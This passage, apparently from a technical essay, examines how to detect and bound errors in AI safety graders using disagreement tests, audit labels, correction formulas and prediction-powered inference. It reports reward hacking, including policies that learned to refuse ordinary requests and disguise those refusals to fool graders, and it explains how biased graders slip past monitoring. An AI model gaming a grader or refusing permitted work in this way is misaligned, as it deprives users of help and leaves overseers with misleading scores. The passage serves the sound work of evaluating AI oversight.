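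KL divergence averages over all outputs, so it can miss a change in a rare kind of reply. If a grader's share of "safe" verdicts rises from 60% to 95% on 1% of replies and stays the same on the rest, the average divergence between its old and new verdicts is only about 0.003.

Collapse can be predicted before training, but only imprecisely. Ding estimated the risk of collapse in 924 runs of a small neural network from measurements of the initial network. When a run that collapsed was compared with one that did not, the collapsed run had the higher estimate 87% of the time. But the estimates were too low on average, at 46%, while 71% of the runs collapsed.

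Ding also grouped the runs into 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size. In 43 of them, the estimate predicted stability but the network usually collapsed. In one, it predicted collapse but the network was usually stable. The estimate was therefore right in 71% of combinations, while predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. Much of its success at ranking came from identifying the networks whose built-in symmetry prevented collapse. A developer could use such an estimate to choose between training set-ups, but a low estimate does not guarantee that a set-up is safe.

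Researchers have made better predictions of failures they can recognize. *SimHack* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts when detectable reward hacking will begin, based on data from 325 training runs on coding problems. Its median error was 11.3% of the true onset time. The dataset includes a record of detected hacking at each step, but no such record exists for a safety grader's mistakes without trusted labels.

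He et al. propose a different kind of measure, the step at which a short majority-vote run collapses. Across seven models, a later collapse was associated with larger gains from ordinary training on true answers. Their definition of collapse depends on the share of correct rewards, which can't be calculated without true answers, although they describe the measure as requiring none.

### Edits, other graders and contradictions

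Some tests can prove that verdicts are wrong without a label for any single reply. They rely on a known relation between labels. If an edit has no bearing on safety, the original and the edited reply must have the same true label, so whenever a grader gives them different verdicts, one verdict is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be the grader's error rates on the originals and the edited copies, and let f be the fraction of pairs with different verdicts. Then

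$$e_1 + e_2 \ge f$$

The same inequality applies to two graders judging the same replies. If they disagree on 20% of the replies, at least one grader is wrong on 10% or more. The inequality gives no upper limit on the error rate, since a grader that gets every reply wrong can have an f of zero.

Someone has to decide which edits are irrelevant to the verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested graders on paraphrases of advice that included a "stronger endorsement" and a "weaker / cautious endorsement" of the same conclusion. More cautious financial advice may be safer, so a changed verdict is not necessarily an error. A high agreement rate can also mean little once chance is taken into account. GPT-4o-Mini's safety verdicts on the paraphrases matched 98.9% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.13.

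Testing edited responses is more useful when the developer also has a saved copy of the grader from earlier in training. If adding a false apology changes 5% of the saved grader's verdicts and 15% of the current grader's, training has amplified an error and not just a view, because the developer has already decided that the apology should not matter. This comparison can detect only the biases that the developer thinks to test.

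Comparing a grader with one from another family can reveal a bias that nobody thought of, but not errors that both graders share. Graders can also disagree widely before training. The six graders tested by Vishnubhotla and colleagues agreed on the safety of advice about matters such as finance and visas no more than chance would predict, so an alarm based on disagreement would go off there before training began.

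Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses disagreement between graders as a logical test. The developer sets a minimum accuracy that every grader must reach on each true label. An alarm goes off if no possible set of true labels would allow all the graders to reach that minimum.

For example, suppose one grader flags 100 of 1,000 replies as unsafe, another flags 400, and both must be right on at least 80% of the unsafe replies and 80% of the safe ones. The first grader can meet the requirement only if at most 125 replies are unsafe. The second labeled only 600 replies safe, so it can meet the requirement only if at most 750 are safe, which means at least 250 are unsafe. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one grader fails the requirement, but the counts don't show which one. If the graders agree on every reply, this check can never detect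 a failure.

The published demonstration used 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, which GPT-4 and the dataset's authors had each judged as a win for the first response, a win for the second, or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) reports in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above about 46%, but the published counts do not support this figure. If one of the two had been right on all 25 comparisons, the other would have been right on 3 of 4 wins for the first response, 10 of 18 wins for the second and all 3 ties, so both would have passed a requirement of 50%. The counts justify an alarm only above about 67%. When judged against the majority of human experts, one of the two was right on only 14% of ties, so even a very poor grader can avoid triggering this kind of alarm.

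### Why a stable, biased grader sets off few alarms

All these signals depend on change, inconsistency or disagreement, but a grader can be wrong without showing any of the three. Suppose that before training, a grader already returned "safe" for the 100 dosage replies 98% of the time, and that the replies are in fact unsafe. Training can raise that share by at most two points, which is less than the margin of error in the earlier example. All eight verdicts on a reply agree about 85% of the time, so most votes produce no training signal. Entropy starts low, the reward starts high, and KL divergence hardly changes. Under Ding's theory, such replies would be among the least likely to contribute to a collapse, because the calculation uses the grader's confidence, not its correctness.

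The remaining tests are little better at detecting this bias. Rerunning the grader gives the same verdict, and so will paraphrasing if the bias doesn't depend on wording. Adding a false apology tests for a different bias. A grader from another model family would reveal the problem only if it judged missing warnings more strictly.

If this grader stays frozen and supplies the reward for a policy, the policy may learn to omit the warning. The reward would rise smoothly, and the same grader's scores for the saved and current policies would show no increase in unsafe replies. Counting the replies that contain the warning would reveal the change, but not whether it matters.

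The developer could also expose the grader's leaning directly by adding the warning to each reply and asking for new verdicts. If the share of "safe" verdicts stays at 98%, the warning probably has little effect on the grader's decision. Whether that is an error depends on the safety policy the developer chooses, which provides the label that the votes could not.

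## What trusted labels can bound

Once a developer has chosen a safety policy, experts can use it to label a sample of replies as safe or unsafe. This audit set shows how often the grader misses unsafe replies and how often it flags safe ones. The developer can use these two error rates to correct the grader's totals and put an upper limit on how many unsafe replies it misses.

### Correcting a reported unsafe rate

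A grader's sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. If u is the true share of unsafe replies, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the grader flags a share f of all replies:

$$f = u\,s + (1-u)(1-c)$$

The first term is the unsafe replies it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for u gives the correction:

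$$u = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders.

Suppose 5% of a policy's replies are unsafe, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. The developer then trains the grader on its own majority verdicts, which lowers its sensitivity to 0.40 and raises its specificity to 0.995, while the replies stay the same.

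| Grader | Replies flagged | Corrected with the old error rates | Corrected with the current error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on votes | 5.4% | 5% | 5% |
| After training on votes | 2.5% | 0.7% | 5% |

The flagged share falls by more than half, although the replies are exactly as unsafe as before. Correcting with the old error rates makes the result even more misleading, so an audit of the original grader is no use for the trained one. (Voting without training could hardly lower sensitivity this far. The grader would have to flag four in ten unsafe replies every time and the other six almost exactly half the time.)

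The same arithmetic applies to a pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the highest acceptable failure rate into a limit on the share of replies a grader may flag. If the developer accepts at most 5% unsafe replies, the limit is 5.4% for the original grader and 2.5% for the trained one. A developer who kept the 5.4% limit after training would accept policies with up to 12% unsafe replies.

The audit set is itself a sample, so the corrected figure has a margin of error. With n graded replies, m₁ unsafe audit items and m₀ safe ones, Lee and colleagues' approximation for the squared standard error is

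$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{u^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-u)^2 c(1-c)}{m_0}\right]$$

Grading takes little effort, so n can be large enough for the first term to be negligible. For the original grader, 100 unsafe and 100 safe audit items then give an estimate of 5% with a margin of about 3.9 points at 95% confidence. Using 30 unsafe and 170 safe items instead reduces the margin to 3.2 points. Safe items matter more because 95% of the replies are safe, and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate applies to all of them.

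The developer could also ignore the grader and have experts label 200 replies drawn at random, which gives a margin of 3.0 points, slightly better than either audit. Lee and colleagues found the same with real graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough there for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

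### How many labels a bound needs

The correction estimates a total, but a developer may also want a guarantee that the grader rarely misses an unsafe reply. If its true miss rate is r, the chance that it catches all of n independent unsafe items is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A grader that misses none of 300 unsafe audit items therefore has a miss rate of at most about 1%. If it misses none of 30, the limit is about 10%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no misses. If the grader misses three of the 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

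If 5% of replies are unsafe, experts would have to label about 6,000 random replies to find 300 unsafe ones. A sample of only the replies that the grader flagged would contain a higher share of unsafe ones, but it would leave out every unsafe reply that the grader missed.

If a check of 300 replies that the grader passed finds none unsafe, that limits the unsafe share of passed replies to 1%. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because if 5% of all replies are unsafe, the grader could still be missing about a fifth of the unsafe ones.

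These limits also assume that the developer has not used the audit items to adjust the grader. For instance, a developer who uses them to choose the threshold for a minority veto needs other items to measure the result.

### A separate sample for each kind of harm

A bound on the overall miss rate barely limits the miss rate for a rare category. If only three of the 300 unsafe items are replies without a necessary warning, a grader that misses all three but nothing else has an overall miss rate of 1%. Even a grader that catches all three could still miss up to 63% of such replies. On SalamahBench, Llama Guard 4 missed nearly all of the hate speech, a much higher miss rate than its average.

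Pooling categories can also make the correction formula inaccurate even when the grader has not changed. Suppose a grader catches 90% of replies that help with weapons and 30% of replies that leave out a warning. If the first kind is twice as common, the overall sensitivity is 70%. If the developer then fixes the weapons problem, only missing warnings remain and the sensitivity drops to 30%. With separate error rates for each category, the developer can recalculate the overall figure when the mix changes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a grader's performance is uneven, and offers a version of its method that accounts for this.

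Sampling ten categories separately, with 300 unsafe items each, takes 3,000 unsafe items. If the samples are independent, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one of the ten 95% limits is wrong. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 530 unsafe items per category for the same 1% limit.

### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a grader's verdicts to make a small random sample of expert labels more precise. The developer grades every reply and has experts label n of them. The estimate of the unsafe rate is

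$$\hat{u} = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_n)$$

where ȳₙ is the share of the n replies that experts call unsafe, and the two ḡ terms are the shares that the grader flags among all replies and among the n. The weight λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels.

Suppose experts find 7% of 200 replies unsafe. The grader flags 7.5% of those 200 but only 5.4% of all replies, which suggests the sample happened to include a higher share of unsafe replies than the full set. With λ at 0.63, the best value for the original grader in the earlier example, the estimate falls from 7% to 5.7%.

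This method doesn't require the grader to be accurate. A poor grader makes the estimate less precise but does not push it in one direction, provided that the labeled replies are a random sample of the ones in question. If r is the correlation between verdicts and labels, the verdicts make n labels worth up to

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

labels. In the earlier example, r² is 0.43 before the grader trains on votes and 0.31 afterward. The verdicts make 200 labels worth about 350 before training and 290 after it, and the estimate centers on the true 5% in both cases.

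Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this with yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels. They also bound r² when the grader is no more capable than the model it evaluates. They express this condition as the grader's agreement with the true labels being at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are good. Under that condition r² is at most ½, so the verdicts can at most double the value of the labels, however many verdicts the developer collects.

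In safety grading, a grader that called every reply safe would be right as often as the policy is safe. A grader meets Dorner and colleagues' condition if it is no more accurate than that, meaning its false alarms equal or outnumber the unsafe replies it catches. The original grader in the example does not meet the condition, because it catches unsafe replies amounting to 3.5% of all replies and raises false alarms on 1.9%. Its labels still gain a factor of only 1.75. Hu and Qu's safety graders raise so many false alarms that they would easily meet the condition for a policy that is rarely unsafe.

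The limit is higher for better graders. Dorner and colleagues show that if a grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the factor can reach 2/ε. But in their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two with yes-or-no verdicts, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

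A grader can agree with the truth most of the time and still add nothing to the expert labels, if its verdicts don't depend on whether a reply is unsafe. For example, when 5% of replies are unsafe, a grader that flags 5% of replies at random agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and flags the right number of replies.

### Calibrating several graders at once

Labels for a few models can also help evaluate others. In the programming study by Jain and colleagues, the 14 graders had also written feedback, which gave 196 acceptance rates, one for each pair of writer and grader. The researchers modeled each rate with the formula for f above and fitted 42 numbers: each writer's true share of valid feedback, and two accuracy rates for each grader. They used human labels for some of the writers to anchor the fit.

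With no human-labeled feedback, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. Labeling one model's feedback reduced that error to about the same level as the minority veto's 2.8 points, and labeling five models' feedback reduced it to 1.2. Labeling the feedback of five models took about 200 hours of human work.

The improvement is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Fitting used five of the six labeled writers and left only one for testing, so the "largest" error was a single error, whereas the veto's 2.8 was the largest of six. The writers were also similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Estimating each writer's rate as the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average.

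Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, asks whether a developer with some labels should keep only the most accurate graders or calibrate the whole panel. In theory, it is better to keep them all. A grader that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can learn from the labels to count the weaker grader's votes in reverse. Li measures performance by log loss, which penalizes assigning low probability to the right answer, so lower is better. On RewardBench, the full panel of 104 graders reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five needed more than 300.

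There is reason to doubt these results. On another test, JudgeBench, the calibrated panel had a log loss of 0.016, which is possible only if it favored the right answer at least 97.7% of the time. Before calibration, the same combined votes did so 73.9% of the time. This kind of calibration mostly rescales one score, which seldom improves accuracy so much, so the figures may reflect something peculiar to the datasets. The tests also covered general preferences and correctness rather than safety. In safety grading, reversing a vote would help only if the calibration could recognize the kind of reply that the grader usually gets wrong.

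### Why a bound expires

An audit measures the grader's errors on outputs that experts have already labeled, but training on the grader's reward then changes what the model produces. An unsafe reply that the grader misses gets the same reward as a safe one, while one that it catches gets less, so training removes the unsafe replies that the grader catches and keeps those it misses.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and a frozen grader catches 35 of them and misses 15. If training replaces the 35 with safe replies and changes nothing else, the true unsafe rate falls from 5% to 1.5%, but the grader now misses every unsafe reply that remains. It flags about 2% of replies, all of them false alarms, and correcting that figure with the grader's old error rates gives an estimated unsafe rate of zero. The result is worse if the unsafe replies it misses are easier to write or get more reward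 than safe ones, because training then makes them more common.

A grader's error rates can differ greatly between two models, even when neither was trained against it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had graders mark Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the comparison much worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

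The cause is the denominator of the correction formula, s + c − 1, which is zero when the grader's verdicts carry no information. It was 0.38 for the verdicts on Qwen but only 0.09 for those on Gemma. Any error in the assumed rates grows as the denominator shrinks. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval more than 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels found the right direction but exaggerated Gemma's lead.

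Fiedler recommends checking whether s + c − 1 differs between the models before sharing an audit. Training also changes the model, so the same check applies before reusing an old audit. The correction formula remains accurate when the unsafe rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates don't. If the rate in the earlier example doubles to 10% and the original grader's error rates stay fixed, the formula still gives 10%. Prediction-powered inference with old labels doesn't have this property, because it assumes that the labels come from the current mix of replies.

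The best evidence that an audit can fail during training comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of true scores and trained smaller graders to imitate it on general instructions. They measured each grader's agreement with the large model on a fixed test set, then froze the graders, used them to reward policies, and had the large model score the policies' new outputs. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

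| Grader | Agreement on the fixed test set | Policies' scores from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no written reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end of training |
| 14B, no written reasoning, with a checklist for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell by the end of training |
| 4B, reasoning learned without examples | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the large model | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the large model | 89.3 | Rose |

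A grader's agreement on the fixed set did not predict whether training with it would lead to reward hacking. The grader with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and the two 4B graders differed by less than one point but led to opposite results. Most policies trained with graders that wrote no reasoning earned the maximum reward from their own grader while their scores from the large model fell. Larger graders delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

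The policies whose scores rose had not improved either. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests and present the refusals in a way that misled graders. One such policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, a grader it had never trained against. A stronger model is therefore not a safe source of trusted labels, and people have to read some of the outputs. These experiments used single graders, not majority votes, and did not measure safety. But a majority vote would not have helped if the outputs misled the grader on most runs.

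To keep the bound current, a developer has to sample new replies from the policy at each checkpoint and have experts label them. If experts find nothing unsafe in 300 random replies, the unsafe rate is at most about 1% at 95% confidence, regardless of the grader's errors. Labeling 200 replies at each of 20 checkpoints takes 4,000 labels. An older audit set is still useful when the grader is also being trained, because running the old and new versions of the grader on the same labeled items shows how its errors have changed.

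### When experts disagree about the label

All these bounds assume that the expert's label is correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling their disagreements. Afrasyab's two clinicians rejected 48% and 30% of the same medical responses, so any single figure for the share of bad responses differs from at least one clinician's rate by nine points or more. Collecting more labels from both clinicians would give a more precise estimate of this difference but wouldn't remove it.

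The grader's error rates also depend on which expert labels the responses. A grader that matched the more lenient clinician perfectly would flag 30 of every 100 responses, while the other clinician rejects 48. Its sensitivity would be 100% by the lenient clinician's labels but at most 63% by the other's.

Having experts choose between "safe" and "unsafe" also hides how many of them consider a reply borderline. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for comparisons between two responses, and the argument applies here too. If 60% of experts choose "safe", it may be that no expert finds the reply borderline, or that half of the experts do and split 60/40 when forced to choose. Both cases produce the same labels, so no analysis of the labels can distinguish them. Allowing experts to answer "borderline" solves this problem.

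BayesJudge keeps a probability for each possible verdict instead of a single label, and estimates how often each rater confuses one verdict with another. On a set of news summaries, its verdicts were less certain for pairs on which people disagreed more. It needs a starting assumption that raters usually report the right verdict.

Experts can also agree on a wrong label. If they overlook 2% of unsafe replies and the grader overlooks the same ones, those replies never enter the audit as unsafe items. After a perfect result on 300 items, the grader's miss rate would then appear to be at most 1%, when the true limit is about 3%.

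The developer can still set a firm bound for replies that every expert calls unsafe, and a separate one for replies that at least one expert calls unsafe. Some doctors would require a warning in dosage replies, and others would not. For replies without the warning, the developer can use the audit to measure how often the grader agrees with each group, but enlarging the audit set won't show which group to follow.
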